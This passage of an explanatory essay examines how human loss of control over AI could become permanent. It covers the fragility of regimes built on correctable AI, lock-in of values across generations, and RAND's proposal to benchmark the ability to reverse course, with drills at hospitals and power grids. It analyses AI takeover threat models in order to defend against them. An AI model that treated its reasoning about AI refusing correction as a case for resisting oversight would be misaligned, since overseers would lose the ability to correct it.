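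A regime is less secure if its AI systems accept correction than if they refuse it. An army of obedient machines follows whoever has authority over it, so a rival who gained that authority would gain the whole army. A disloyal heir could dismantle the system with one order, and so could a dictator who had a change of heart after 300 years. Over a very long time, one of these events becomes likely even if the chance each year is small, unless that chance keeps shrinking. A ruler might reduce it by living forever or designing loyal heirs, but would still have to avoid every mistake and every quarrel with the rest of the ruling group.

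These mechanisms also mostly explain how a few people could keep control permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe only on some views of what humanity's potential requires. For all humans to lose control to AI that never resists them, everyone would have to keep declining to use their authority. The most plausible way this could become permanent is through the design of new generations, which doesn't require a dictator. MacAskill worries that parents and societies could each pass on the moral views of their time so exactly that nobody was left to question them. If those views included the belief that machines should make all the important decisions, people could keep the power to correct AI and never use it.

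This would require nearly every society to make the same choice, using technology that doesn't yet exist. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events this century will have effects that last as long as civilisation does. He expects them to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI taking control. These are his judgements rather than the results of a model. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that a society with even a small, constant chance each year of entering a stable state will probably enter one eventually. This applies to free societies as well as dictatorships, so people who had regained control would still have to protect it.

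### Measuring the way back

If the loss of control becomes permanent as the chance of recovery falls, people could try to detect that fall while they can still reverse it. In a RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations "benchmark reversibility capacity", that is, assess whether they could restore human decision-making if people began to lose influence faster. To keep that ability, organisations would have to retain human experts, knowledge of how the organisation works, and ways for people to deliberate together.

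They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The right level would depend partly on how easily people could reverse course in each area.

A hospital could hold a yearly drill to test whether its staff can still schedule operations without AI. For one day, they would do the scheduling themselves, and managers would record how many patients they treated, how many mistakes they made, and how many of the staff knew what to do. Repeating the drill would show a trend that a single result could not. If the staff could handle 80 percent of the usual operations in the first year, 60 percent in the fifth and 30 percent in the tenth, the hospital would know that it was losing this ability long before it needed it. The drill would also give the staff some of the practice that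 preserves skill in Park and colleagues' model.

Switching off the AI that runs a power grid or a national food supply would be too dangerous, even for a day, so operators would have to test human takeover one district at a time or in simulations. They would also need to test who has the authority to take over, because trained staff are little use if only the company that owns the AI is allowed to change its instructions. A drill can't measure whether people would want control back. A company that keeps spare staff for an emergency has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, so the companies that most need the test may be the least willing to pay for it unless a regulator requires it of every company.
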